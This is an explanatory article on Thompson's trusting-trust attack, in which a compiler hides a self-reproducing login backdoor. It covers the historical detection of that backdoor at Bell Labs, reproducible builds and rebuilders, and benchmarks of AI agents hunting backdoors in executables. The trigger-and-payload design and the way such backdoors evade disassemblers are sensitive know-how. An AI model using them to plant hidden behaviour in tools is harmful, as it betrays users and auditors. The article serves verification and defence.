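# Trusting-trust compiler attacks, diverse double-compiling, and independent checks on AI

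## Source code, executables and compilers

A compiler translates source code, the text programmers write, into an executable, the instructions a computer runs. People who check software for hidden faults mostly read the source code and trust the compiler to translate it faithfully. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed that a compiler can contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that gives its author access the users never agreed to, with no trace of it in the compiler's own source code. Programmers have since developed ways to expose such a compiler, and researchers now face a related difficulty when they audit AI systems.

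### From text to machine instructions

Source code is the program text that people write and review. An executable is the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Programmers often call executables "binaries", but *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David Wheeler, 2009) avoids the term because modern computers store all data, including source code, in binary codes. A compiler is itself an executable that takes source code as input and produces another executable.

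One line of the programming language C is enough to show the translation. The University of Kentucky's *Machine-Level Programming I* (2016), a set of lecture slides, gives this one:

```
C source code:       *dest = t;
Assembly language:   movq %rax, (%rbx)
Machine code:        48 89 03
```

The C line stores the value `t` at the place in memory that `dest` points to. Assembly language is a readable notation for single machine instructions. Here it tells the processor to copy eight bytes from one register (a small storage slot inside the processor) to the memory address held in another. The last line shows the same instruction in the executable as three bytes in base-sixteen notation, without the names `t` and `dest`.

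Other lines change more when compiled. For `return x*12;`, the compiler in the same slides produces two instructions to calculate the result. The first computes x + 2x, and the second shifts that result two binary places to the left, which multiplies it by four. The answer is right for every x, but the executable contains neither a multiplication instruction nor the number 12. Compilers make such substitutions, called optimisations, throughout a program, mostly to make it run faster.

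The compiler is one of several programs that turn source code into an executable. In the process described in the University of Kentucky slides, the compiler turns C into assembly text, an assembler turns that text into machine code with gaps where one file refers to another, and a linker fills the gaps and adds code from libraries of ready-made functions. Harvey Mudd College's course notes put a preprocessing step before these, which handles directives such as the one that includes another file. Together, these programs and the scripts that run them in order are called the toolchain. A fault in any part of it can end up in the executable, so people discussing this problem often say "the compiler" to mean the whole toolchain.

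### Why reviewers read source, and what they assume when they do

Source code keeps the things a reader needs: names, comments, and a structure that follows the programmer's reasoning. The database product InterBase shows how much this can matter. As Wheeler recounts, a developer at the software company Borland put a secret account into it around 1994, with the user name "politically" and the password "correct". It gave full control of the database, and customers could not remove it by normal means. Borland sold the product with this account in it for about six years. In July 2000 the company published the source code, and outside developers found the account in less than six months. (The founder of InterBase, who had left before the change, thought its purpose was innocent: it let one part of the database talk to another.)

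Source review can also miss malicious code. In 2003 an unknown attacker tried to put a backdoor in the Linux operating system by adding two lines to its source code. The lines used a single equals sign, which assigns a value in C, where a reader would expect a double one, which compares two values, so they looked like a routine test. The developers recognised the attack after the project's record-keeping tools flagged a discrepancy. A reviewer with less reason for suspicion might have missed it.

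Executables are much harder to read than source code. A disassembler turns machine code back into assembly language, but it recovers only what the University of Kentucky slides call an "approximate rendition" of the assembly text, without the comments or the reasoning. For the multiplication above, a reader would have to work out "times twelve" from a sum and a shift, then interpret every other instruction in the file the same way. Wheeler considers it impractical to review the executables of industrial compilers closely and repeatedly, because the files are large and complex and change with every release.

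Reviewers read the source and assume that the executable matches it, or in technical terms, *corresponds* to it. By Wheeler's definition, an executable corresponds to source code if and only if it always behaves as the source specifies, provided that the environment it runs in behaves correctly. Errors caused by a broken processor therefore don't count against the executable. The definition is demanding because "always" covers every input, including those that nobody will ever test. A login program that accepts one secret password besides the proper ones will pass any test that doesn't use that password, but it still doesn't correspond to source code that makes no provision for it.

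An executable can correspond exactly to its source and still be unsafe, because a compiler that translates the source accurately also translates any backdoor in it. Trusting an executable therefore requires knowing both that the source is acceptable and that the executable corresponds to it, and reading the source can establish only the first. Wheeler calls an executable that does not correspond to its supposed source *corrupted*, whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

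A reviewer can't check whether an executable matches its source by compiling the source with another compiler and looking for the same file. Wheeler gives the example of a C program that prints the result of 2+2. Two sound compilers will almost certainly produce different executables from it, though both will print 4. Even two versions of one compiler, or one version with different settings, can produce very different machine code. No general procedure can decide, for every pair of executables, whether they behave alike. A tool might check an executable directly against its source, but Wheeler expects it to be about as complex as a compiler, and the tool itself would then need to be checked.

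### Compilers that compile themselves

The question of correspondence is hardest for compilers, because programmers tend to write a compiler in the language that it compiles. The C compiler that Thompson worked with was itself a C program, which he called one of the trade's "chicken and egg" problems. Building such a compiler requires an earlier version of it. For example, the developers use the executable of version 4 to compile the source of version 5, then use the resulting executable to build version 6.

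The line has to start somewhere else, since no compiler for a language exists when the language is new. The programming language Go has an unusually well documented line. Its first compilers were C programs. In 2015 the Go developers were replacing the remaining C programs in the toolchain with Go ones, and Russ Cox (2015), in *Go 1.5 Bootstrap Plan*, put the consequence as a question: how do you build Go if you need Go built already? His answer was that anyone building version 1.5 would need version 1.4, the last one with a compiler in C. Later versions need later ancestors. By the minimum requirements that the Go project publishes, the shortest line of descent for version 1.25 within the main toolchain runs as follows:

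| To build this version of Go | one needs at least |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | Go 1.22 |
| 1.22 | Go 1.20 |
| 1.20 | Go 1.17 |
| 1.17 | Go 1.4 |
| 1.4 | a C toolchain |

The chain continues past the last row, because something had to build the C toolchain too. Few people trace it back even one row. According to the project's instructions, most users will install a precompiled package rather than build Go, and those who do build it can use a recent ready-made executable as the Go compiler that the build needs.

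A little notation makes the dependence plain. Write c(S, E) for the executable that results when the compiler executable E compiles the source code S. Let S1 to S5 be the sources of five successive versions of a compiler, E1 to E5 their executables, and X the foreign tool that compiled the first. Then:

```
E1 = c(S1, X)
E5 = c(S5, E4)
   = c(S5, c(S4, c(S3, c(S2, c(S1, X)))))
```

If E4 translates accurately, E5 behaves as S5 specifies, whatever happened earlier. But reading S4 cannot establish that E4 translates accurately, because E4 is sure to behave as S4 specifies only if E3 translated accurately, and E3 depends on E2 in the same way. Even a complete archive of S1 to S5, with no malicious code in it, does not show what X did or whether any of the executables changed while stored on disk. The executables have their own history, which few people record or examine as carefully as that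 of the source.

Ordinary bugs can already pass from one compiler executable to the next. The build procedure that Cox laid out compiles the new Go compiler twice from the same source, first with Go 1.4 and then with the compiler produced by the first step. The second executable may be faster or more stable because it was built with the new version's improved compiler and libraries. Cox warns that if the new version of Go has more bugs, the rebuilt compiler will too, so he made it possible to turn off the second round when debugging.

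### Hashes

Much of the work of checking executables is determining whether two files are identical. When both files are on one machine, a program can compare them bit by bit. When they are on different machines, people compare their hashes. A cryptographic hash function computes a short string of fixed length from a file of any length, and this string serves as the file's fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the file contains a sentence or an operating system.

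The fingerprint is useful for two reasons. First, according to the hash standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), any change to the input, accidental or deliberate, will with very high probability change the hash. Second, according to NIST's *Hash Functions*, an approved function should make it computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash, or to find a second input that matches the hash of a given one. An attacker therefore cannot feasibly adjust a corrupted executable to match the genuine one's fingerprint. If two people compute the same hash for their copies, they can take the copies to be identical.

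A hash doesn't reveal what a file contains, and two copies of a corrupted compiler have the same hash. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because a single different date stamp in a file of many megabytes changes the hash as completely as a backdoor would.

### Independent checks

Compiler developers use this kind of comparison as a standard check on their products. According to *Makefile Targets*, a page of the manual for the GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), a normal build produces the compiler three times. The compiler already on the machine builds the first copy, the first copy builds the second, and the second builds the third. The second and third copies should match, because the first and second copies, which built them, come from the same source and should make the same choices when they translate. If the results differ, something has gone wrong, and developers find many honest mistakes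 this way.

A match proves less. Wheeler, following an analysis by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, points out that the test exercises only the language features used in the compiler's own source, so a compiler can mistranslate every other feature and still pass. His more serious objection is that if the compiler that started the process was deliberately corrupted, all three copies descend from it, and the last two can match while both are corrupted. The comparison accurately detects differences between those two copies, but it cannot reveal corruption that both inherited.

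Most of the tools an investigator would use have the same weakness. If she suspects the compiler on her machine, she can look at its machine code with a disassembler, watch it run in a debugger, or compute its hash and compare that with a published value. These tools are all executables, and on many systems the suspect compiler, or an ancestor of it, built them all. If she finds nothing, the compiler may be sound, or the tools may have been unable to show her the fault. She lacks an independent check, one whose result the thing being examined could not have influenced.

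By 1996, engineers had recognised a milder form of this problem. NIST guidance from that year on independent software verification called for technical, managerial and financial independence. The checkers must not have worked on the software, and they should use or develop their own test and analysis tools whenever possible. If they have to share a compiler or assembler with the developers, they should first test it to make sure it does not mask errors in the software they are examining. Such tests suit accidental errors, which are not designed to evade them. They offer much less protection against a compiler that misbehaves only on particular inputs, because tests cover only some inputs and correspondence requires the executable to behave as the source code specifies on all of them. Separate management and budgets do not help either, because two teams that rely on the same corrupted compiler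 can fail together. Engineers call such a shared source of error a common cause.

People concerned with AI became interested in trusting-trust attacks because AI systems now write much of the code, data and tests that developers use to build and examine AI systems. If a model has a fault, the tools it helped make may share that fault or miss it, and an audit that found no problems would then be hard to interpret.

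## How a compiler can hide a backdoor from its own users

Karger and Schell (1974), two US Air Force officers, described this kind of backdoor ten years before Thompson's lecture. In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, they looked for weaknesses in Multics, a time-sharing operating system that they later called the most secure one then available. They wanted to know how an intruder who had broken in once could keep a way back in, which they called a trap door. A trap door was easy to hide in an executable because it appeared in no program listing, but recompiling the program from its source removed it.

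An intruder could get around this by changing the compiler. Most of the Multics supervisor, the part of the system with full control of the machine, was written in PL/I, as was the PL/I compiler. An altered compiler could test whether its input was part of the supervisor and, if so, add a trap door to the executable. A similar test for its own source would let the alteration survive when the compiler was recompiled. Karger and Schell did not build such a compiler, but they thought it was practical and would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler attacks, which had come to less than $4,000. They added that an altered assembler would work just as well.

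Karger and Schell (2002) recount in *Thirty Years Later* that they planted an ordinary trap door in the Multics development system at MIT to see how far it would spread, and that the manufacturer, Honeywell, then shipped it to the Pentagon. The trap door was harmless unless one instruction was changed, and they had hinted at it in their 1974 evaluation. Even so, nobody noticed it until about a year after the evaluation was published, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system. Recompiling would have removed a trap door of this sort, but not one that the compiler put back.

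Thompson read about the idea in the Air Force evaluation and built a working version. By the time of his lecture he had lost the reference, so he credited an "Unknown Air Force Document".

### Thompson's three steps

Thompson began with an old programming puzzle: write a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. The obvious attempt never ends, because the program must contain the text that it prints, and that text must contain the instruction to print it. The solution is to store most of the program once, as data, and use the data twice. An English sentence can do the same:

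> Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks: "Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole sentence again. A program that works this way has roughly the following form:

```
data = (the text of the two instructions below)
print a line that defines the data
print the data again, as ordinary program text
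```

Self-reproducing programs matter for the attack because another program can easily write one, and because they can carry any amount of extra material, which they copy along with the rest of their code.

A compiler executable can contain information that its source lacks. In C, a backslash followed by a letter stands for a character that is inconvenient to type, such as `\n` for a new line. The compiler has to turn `\n` into the number that represents a new line on that machine, but its source doesn't include the number. The source has a rule equivalent to "if the letter after the backslash is n, return `\n`". This circular-looking rule works because the executable that compiles it already contains the number.

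Thompson then supposed that a programmer wants to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. She can't start with the circular form, because the existing compiler has no value for `\v` and will reject the line. So she goes through two versions:

```
First version:     if the letter after the backslash is v, return 11
Second version:    if the letter after the backslash is v, return '\v'
```

She looks up the number 11 in a table of character codes, compiles the first version and installs the result as the official compiler. She can then switch to the second version, because the installed executable already has a value for `\v`. Each later compiler gets the number from the one that compiled it, even though 11 no longer appears in the source. Thompson compared this to learning, since the compiler is told something once and then passes it on. The missing number is harmless here, but a programmer can remove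 a backdoor from the source in the same way once an executable contains it.

For the last step, Thompson added two tests to the compiler:

```
to compile a piece of source code:
    if it matches the login program:
        compile it with a secret extra password added
    if it matches the compiler:
        compile it with both of these tests added
    otherwise:
        compile it as written
```

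The login program checks users' names and passwords. With the login test in place, Thompson could enter the system as any user. But anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the test, and if Thompson had deleted it from the source, the next compiler built from that source would have lacked it. The compiler test solves this problem by inserting both tests into each new compiler. Because it has to insert a copy of itself, it uses the self-reproducing technique from the first step. The attacker compiles the altered source once with an unmodified compiler, installs the result, and restores the original source.

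| Generation | What the compiler's source contains | What compiles it | What the new executable contains | What a reviewer of the source sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both hidden tests | An honest compiler | Both hidden tests | The backdoor, if she looks before the attacker restores the source |
| 2 | No hidden tests | The generation 1 executable | Both hidden tests | Nothing wrong |
| 3 | No hidden tests, some new features | The generation 2 executable | Both hidden tests and the new features | Nothing wrong |

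Generations 2 and 3 also add the secret password to any login program they compile, even though that program's source is clean too.

The notation c(S, E), for the result of compiling source S with executable E, makes the difficulty precise. Let S be the clean source of a compiler, H an honest executable of it and B a compromised one. Then:

```
c(S, H) = H
c(S, B) = B
```

Each executable reproduces itself from the same source, S. Which one a user has therefore depends on which one someone installed at the start, not on anything in S.

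### Triggers, payloads and fragility

In Wheeler's terms, a trigger is the condition that sets off hidden behaviour, and a payload is the code that carries it out. A useful attack needs at least two triggers, one for code that gives the attacker something of value and one for code that copies the attack into the next compiler. It also depends on the victims not noticing.

Both triggers have to recognize programs that other people keep changing. Thompson's code searches for one particular line of the login program, character by character. If a maintainer renames a variable in that line, the match fails and the next login program is clean. A failure of the compiler trigger sets the attack back further, because the new compiler is clean and so are its descendants, unless someone goes back to an older executable. An attacker could loosen the match to allow for such changes, but then the trigger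 might fire on an unrelated program and cause a fault that somebody investigates. Wheeler calls this susceptibility to failure "fragility".

Thompson's backdoor would have failed on the version of Unix released in June 1974. It works in the preprocessor, which in that version skipped any file that didn't begin with the character `#`. The compiler's own source file didn't begin with `#`, so the backdoor could not have copied itself.

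Attackers can compensate by using many narrow triggers, so that if an edit disables one, others still fire. They can aim at several parts of the compiler and at several targets, such as the login program and the networking code, then use any backdoor that survives to get back in and install new triggers. If hidden code malfunctions after a change, the symptoms look like an ordinary compiler bug, and a programmer who works around the bug leaves the attack in place. Each extra trigger adds code that someone might notice, so Wheeler expects attackers to limit the number. But defenders can't count on an attack being fragile, because they can't tell whether an attack they can't see has already broken.

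### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson explains the method in his lecture but says little about his experiment. In 2023, he mentioned after a talk that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, who had planned the Go compiler's move from C to Go, wrote to ask for the code and received it. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) published the program with a commentary and ran it on an emulator of the Sixth Edition of Unix. He dates the program to between June 1974 and June 1975, soon after the Air Force evaluation.

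The backdoor consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It edits source text, though Cox had imagined that it would match patterns in the compiler's internal representation of a program. As the preprocessor reads each line of source, the hidden code compares it with a few known lines from the login program and the compiler, and adds its own text after a match. The rest of the compiler then translates the altered text as usual. If a programmer asks to see the preprocessor's output, the hidden code does nothing, so she sees the original text.

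Cox built a clean compiler of 10,724 bytes and a compromised one of 12,918. When he compiled the untouched source with the compromised compiler, the result was again 12,918 bytes. He installed it, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the system administrator with the password "codenih". He also wrote a modern version of the backdoor for the Go compiler, which changes the text that a simple test program prints. This backdoor remained after he restored the source, checked with version control that no changes were left, and reinstalled the compiler.

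In the 1970s Thompson let one other group at Bell Labs, the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group, take the compromised compiler. People disagree about whether the group found the backdoor. Wheeler writes that the attack "was never detected" but gives no source for that statement, though his next sentence cites an account from 2000 for Thompson's assurance that the compiler never left Bell Labs. Thompson's 2023 remarks, as Cox quotes them, are close to Wheeler's version. Thompson said the group broke the backdoor because of "some technical effect" without finding out what it was.

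Dennis Ritchie (1982), who designed C and was Thompson's closest collaborator, recalled in *Joy of reproduction* that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied the preprocessor's executable from another system. John Mashey, who used one of the affected machines, replied the same day in a message that Plotnick (1983) reposted in *Need trojan horse info*. According to Mashey, the group noticed a name in the executable's list of functions that appeared nowhere in the source. He thought they would never have found the backdoor if Thompson hadn't lazily made it a separate function, and doubted that anyone would have understood it if Thompson hadn't left his files lying around on the research machine.

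Later recollections document the extra byte better. In the mailing-list thread *Thompson trojan put into practice*, McIlroy (2021) praised the PWB group for finding the backdoor without looking for it. Thompson (2021) replied that the group had seen the compiler grow by one byte when they recompiled it and by another the next time, and had played with it until the self-reproducing part broke. He wrote that the extra byte was his own bug and that he wasn't sure they ever realised what was going on. Linderman (2021) recalled that a colleague, Larry Wehr, possibly because of the extra byte, had run `nm`, which lists the names in an executable, and had found a function that wasn't in the source.

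Mashey's account deserves the most weight because he was on the receiving side and wrote within about seven years of the events, and Linderman's memory agrees with his. The claim that the backdoor was "never detected" is therefore probably inaccurate. The group saw that something was wrong, and Mashey's message suggests that at least some of them learned the cause. Thompson may not have known how far they got. Cox also corrects the detail about the byte. Unix at that time rounded the size of executables up to an even number, so the file would have grown by two bytes at every second build.

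A more careful attacker would have left neither clue. The compromised compiler was about a fifth larger than the honest one, yet nobody seems to have noticed, probably because the group had no honest executable of the same version for comparison. According to Mashey's message, an old compiler often couldn't compile the newest compiler source, so the group routinely took the new source and the new executable together.

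There is no good evidence that the backdoor left Bell Labs. Ritchie promised that no distributed version of Unix had contained it. The *Jargon File*, a dictionary of programmers' slang, repeats a rumour that it reached the research company BBN, where someone used it to log in as "kt". Cox rejects the rumour because the hidden code accepts the secret password only for accounts that already exist.

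### Why the ordinary checks fail

From the second generation on, reviewing the source can't reveal the trap door, because the source is clean. Recompiling from reviewed source, the remedy the Pentagon had in mind, works against a trap door in any single executable. But it fails if the compromised compiler does the recompiling, because compiling the compiler's clean source S with the compromised binary B produces B again (c(S, B) = B).

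The compiler bootstrap test, the threefold build that GCC uses, misses the backdoor for the same reason. It checks that a compiler reproduces itself, which a backdoored compiler must also do for the attack to succeed. If the test starts from B, all three copies are B, so the last two match and the test passes. Cox's session on the emulator shows this. His first rebuilt compiler differed from its parent in six bytes, because the executable contained the name of the source file, which he had changed. After one more rebuild, the new compiler and its parent were identical, and both contained the backdoor.

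Functional testing would expose the login backdoor only if a tester tried the secret password. Even if she knew that it consisted of seven lower-case letters, there would be about eight billion possibilities. Testing the compiler is also unlikely to reveal the attack. One method that Wheeler discusses generates random programs, compiles each with two different compilers and compares how the compiled programs behave. This can expose ordinary errors, but a random program is very unlikely to resemble the login program closely enough to make the compiler insert the backdoor.

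The remaining place to look is the executable itself. Wheeler writes that Thompson's demonstration also compromised the disassembler so that it didn't show the hidden instructions. Thompson doesn't mention this in his lecture, and the code that Cox published acts on only two programs, the compiler and the login program. Wheeler's claim also fits poorly with Mashey's story, in which a routine listing of names revealed the backdoor. Thompson may have had another version. In any case, the method would work because the compiler builds the disassembler, so an attacker can add a third trigger that makes the disassembler omit certain instructions.

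This defence takes the attacker more work than the others do. He has to deal separately with the disassembler, the debugger, `nm`, and any other tool that displays a file's contents or size, and each needs a trigger that can break. An investigator can avoid all these triggers by copying the suspect file to a machine with unrelated tools, where she would see the true machine code. Until recently, the amount of code would have made it difficult to inspect.

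### AI agents that read executables

In 2026 AI agents can do much of this reading, and several groups have measured how well.

BinaryAudit is the test closest to this problem. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-source network programs, compiled the programs, and removed the names that help a reader navigate the code. They gave AI agents the executables and reverse-engineering tools, but no source code. The agents had to decide whether a program contained a backdoor and, in most tasks, give the address of the function that held it.

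The model Claude Opus 4.5 found one backdoor in less than five minutes. It noticed that a web server's library used a function for running system commands, traced the code that called the function, and found that an outsider could send commands in an undocumented part of a web request. The later Claude Opus 4.6 missed a seven-line backdoor that the testers thought embarrassingly obvious. It found the right function and saw that it ran system commands, but assumed this was a legitimate feature and never checked where the commands came from.

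Claude Opus 4.6 solved 49% of the detection tasks, and across all the models tested, 28% of the answers on clean programs reported a problem that wasn't there. *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page maintained by Quesma, the company behind the test, shows that false-alarm rates differ widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. If it checked a thousand executables and one was compromised, it would raise about 170 false alarms and have about an even chance of catching the compromised one. A version of GPT-5.2 found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. An alarm from that model would be well worth following up, although 33 tasks are far too few to establish the false-alarm rate of under 0.001% that Grabowski and colleagues think practical use requires.

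Those models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones read machine code far better. Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*, relays OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering problems built from private programs so that models can't recognise the code from their training. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the problems on one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best results took a lot of computing, and the problems test general understanding of executables, not the detection of planted backdoors. Still, an agent that can work out what an unfamiliar program does has most of the skill needed to detect a backdoor. The security company Intezer went further and used AI to rebuild source code for Slack, Apple's Finder and a piece of malware from their executables and the vendors' documentation,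 according to Zorz (2026) in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*.

The old premise therefore no longer holds in its original form. Someone who suspects a compiler can now have an agent read its executable closely, and again at each release, at a cost that many organisations could bear. They would also have the compiler's source, which the agents in BinaryAudit lacked. Their agent can try to match each function in the executable to the source that accounts for it, and a function with no counterpart is the clue that Mashey described. Attackers could try to disguise their code. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench*, a benchmark from August 2026, protects its programs with more than ten techniques for frustrating analysis, but heavily disguised machine code would itself be suspicious in a compiler whose source is plain.

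If an agent reads an executable and finds nothing suspicious, its user is still far from knowing that the executable corresponds to its source. Optimisation changes the code so much that the agent has to judge, function by function, whether each difference is innocent, and Claude Opus 4.6 got this kind of judgement wrong. An attacker can run the same public models against the backdoor and revise it until they miss it. The agent also depends on its tools, and a compromised disassembler would mislead it as easily as it would mislead a person.

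### Attacks in the wild

Criminals and virus writers have attacked compilers, though the known cases spread differently from Thompson's attack. Win32.Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, infected installations of Delphi, a commercial programming tool, and its original version did nothing but spread. It altered a standard library that the Delphi compiler builds into almost every program, although Wheeler describes it as modifying the compiler itself. When an infected program ran on a machine with Delphi installed, the virus took the source of a library file, added its own code, compiled the file with the victim's compiler and replaced the original. From then on, nearly every program the developer compiled there carried the virus to its users, some of whom were Delphi developers themselves.

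Induc therefore spread through the toolchain, and a developer could read all of her own source code without finding it. But it had no trigger for the compiler's source. It spread between installations when someone ran an infected program, not through compiling the compiler as Thompson's backdoor did. Replacing the library with a clean copy removed it, at least until another infected program ran on the machine.

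XcodeGhost, which came to light in September 2015, was malware spread through altered copies of Xcode, Apple's package of programming tools. Many iPhone developers in China had downloaded Xcode from a file-sharing service because they found Apple's servers slow. Someone had added a malicious library to those copies, and the tools linked it into the apps developers built. The apps, among them a version of WeChat, collected information about users' devices and sent it to the attacker's servers. The apps did not infect other copies of Xcode, and the altered Xcode did not reproduce itself, so each affected developer had downloaded a bad copy and could have discovered this by comparing it with Apple's.

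A compiler can also add unwanted code with no attacker involved. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015. In 2016 programmers discovered that an update to it was quietly inserting calls into their programs that reported on the programs' use. Microsoft had chosen this behaviour, so the compiler's executable may well have matched its source code.

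Cox thinks attackers have little need for Thompson's method because easier ones work. They can publish a malicious package for strangers to download, or interfere with a supplier's build process, as happened to SolarWinds and the compression tool xz. That would explain why known attacks on compilers are rare, but the number of known attacks is weak evidence of the total. Induc copied itself onto many machines and XcodeGhost sent data over the internet from popular apps, so both gave investigators much more to notice than a backdoor that waited in one compiler for one password would.

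## Making builds reproducible so that others can check them

Most people run executables that somebody else compiled. An outsider could check one by compiling the same source and comparing the two files, but she can't treat a difference as a sign of tampering if honest builds also differ. Many do, for example because a packaging tool writes the current date into its output. The first practical step is therefore to make a build produce the same bytes every time.

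Members of the community behind Debian, a widely used version of Linux, launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015 to bring this about for free software. By the project's definition, which Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, repeats, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. The software's authors or distributors decide which features of the environment count. Write b(S, T, V) for the file that results from source S, the stated toolchain and settings T, and everything else V, such as the clock, the machine and the directory. The build is reproducible when

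```
b(S, T, V1) = b(S, T, V2)     for every V1 and V2
```

The toolchain T is the same on both sides.

### Recording the inputs

A rebuilder has to know S and T exactly, but someone who downloads a package often has only the finished file. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes reproducibility, which assumes the inputs are known, from verifiability, which requires that an outsider can recover them from the published file and its metadata. Debian's build machines make each package verifiable by writing a `.buildinfo` file that lists the versions of the compiler, libraries and other packages present during the build. Such records help even when the bytes don't match. Brett Cannon, a developer of the Python language, notes that they make it easier to spot a build that used a tool already known to be compromised (Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*).

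The inputs also have to stay available. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, rebuilds each app when publishing it. In a study summarised in the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), Nanni, Malka and colleagues later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already reproduced once. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those builds still matched, so about 78% of the original set could be reproduced again. Most of the failures came from libraries and tools that had since disappeared.

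### Removing accidental differences

With S and T fixed, any remaining difference comes from V. The usual causes are well known:

| What varies | How it reaches the executable or package | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | A tool writes the moment of the build into a file | Leave it out, or use a fixed date |
| File paths | Debugging information records the directory where the build ran | Replace the directory with a fixed name |
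| File order | An archive tool packs files in whatever order the disk returns them | Sort the names first |
| Locale and time zone | Language settings change how a tool sorts words or prints dates | Set both explicitly |
| Random seeds | A tool generates a random identifier, or stores a table in random order | Fix the seed, or derive it from the source |
| Parallelism | Several jobs add to one file as they finish | Combine their results in a fixed order |

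Timestamps cause the most trouble for reproducible builds. Levsen, who has worked on the problem since 2014, lists the common causes of failure on a slide as "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice, and then "all the rest".

The standard fix for differing dates is `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, an environment variable, which is a named setting that every program in the build can read. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* explains that the variable holds the time of the last change to the source, in seconds since the start of 1970. Debian takes the value from the latest entry in a package's change log, and a project that uses the version-control system Git can take it from the latest commit, or recorded change. The formal specification from Reproducible Builds requires build tools to use this value wherever they would otherwise embed the current time, so the output looks as if the build happened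 at that instant.

Turning back the machine's clock would not be enough, because a long build takes a different amount of time on each run, so a date written near the end would still vary. Some developers of build tools have objected that giving a program a different time when it requests the current one is lying. The project replies that users can already set their clocks to any time, and that a user who sets the variable has chosen what time the build should use. It would prefer tools to embed no date at all, because in every case so far something else, such as a version number, has worked better.

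A developer who builds twice in one directory on one laptop will miss many of these faults. The second build should use a different directory, time zone, language setting, host name and number of processors, with the clock set to a different day. The project's tool `disorderfs` helps by presenting files to the build inconsistently, for example in a changed order. Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists the differences that its release managers expect between the original build machine and a rebuilder. These differences, which must not change the resulting package, include the system time, processor model, number of cores, memory, kernel version and file order.

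One matching build is therefore weak evidence. In April 2026 a user of Arch Linux, another version of Linux, ran local tests in which five packages appeared to match, although Arch's own service had marked them as unreproducible (tropicalia, 2026). An Arch developer suggested in reply that such packages might change with the host name or time zone.

### A mismatch from symptom to repair

Suppose that a small C program contains this line:

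```
puts("hello, built " __DATE__ " " __TIME__);
```

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` and `__TIME__` with the moment of compilation. Two people compile the program with the same version of GCC and get different hashes, which tell them that the files differ but not where. They run `diffoscope`, a comparison tool that unpacks archives and translates the contents of executables into readable form. Simplified, its output looks like this:

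```
--- first/hello
+++ second/hello
    build ID
-     a91c...
+     07be...
    read-only data
-     hello, built Dec  1 2026 10:15:02
+     hello, built Dec  1 2026 10:16:40
```

The two differences have the same cause. The linker computes the build ID, an identifying number, from the contents of the file, so the ID changes whenever anything else in the file does. Sometimes the build ID is the only visible difference. Gevers (2026), writing for Debian's release team, warns of packages where the build process has moved the real difference into separate debugging files, which Debian's automatic comparison does not yet cover.

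Here the second difference leads straight to the line of source. The simplest repair is to delete the date. If the developers want to keep it, they can run this command before compiling:

```
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=$(git log -1 --pretty=%ct)
```

If the latest commit dates from noon UTC on 1 November 2026, the value is 1793534400, and GCC 7 and later will write `Nov  1 2026 12:00:00` in every build. The hashes now match, but they differ again when the two developers build with debugging information in different directories. `diffoscope` shows `/home/ana/hello` in one file and `/tmp/build` in the other. GCC's option `-ffile-prefix-map=$PWD=.` replaces the current directory's path with a dot, which makes the files identical.

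Fixing some faults requires switching tools. The GNOME desktop's clock program stopped being reproducible in a test version of release 50 because its sound files contained a serial number. Jeremy Bicha, who had reported the bug, fixed it by producing the files with a different audio encoder, according to the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026).

### Who does the rebuilding

Once a build is reproducible, people other than the distributor can check it. Many of them use `rebuilderd`, a server program that monitors a distribution's official packages, tries to rebuild each one and compares the result with the published file. For Debian, it reads the `.buildinfo` file, installs the same tool versions and repeats the build. It can also issue attestations, which are signed statements of a result, and it now publishes the keys needed to check the signatures (Reproducible Builds, September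 2025). In May 2026 Levsen counted five or six instances for Debian, about five for Arch and one for Fedora. He asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him, and appealed for more instances.

An ordinary digital signature shows who released a file. Reproducible builds add a check on what that person built, as Malka and Engelen (2026) put it in *Lila*. Their system, also called Lila, spreads this checking across volunteers' machines. It works with Nix, a package manager that identifies each build by a hash of its full recipe, including its tools. After each build on a volunteer's machine, Lila signs the hash of the recipe together with the hashes of the output and sends them to a shared database. An experimental version had collected more than 150,000 reports by early 2026. The database still runs on one central server. Whoever controlled it could withhold reports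 of a mismatch, but would need a volunteer's key to forge that volunteer's report.

Published hashes protect only people who check them, so some tools now enforce the check. With `repro-threshold`, a Debian user can refuse any package unless at least m of n chosen rebuilders have reproduced it. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration in which the program intercepts each download and requests a signed statement from each of two independent rebuilders before allowing installation. All of the package's dependencies must pass too. Setting m equal to n gives the strictest rule, but then one offline rebuilder can block a security update.

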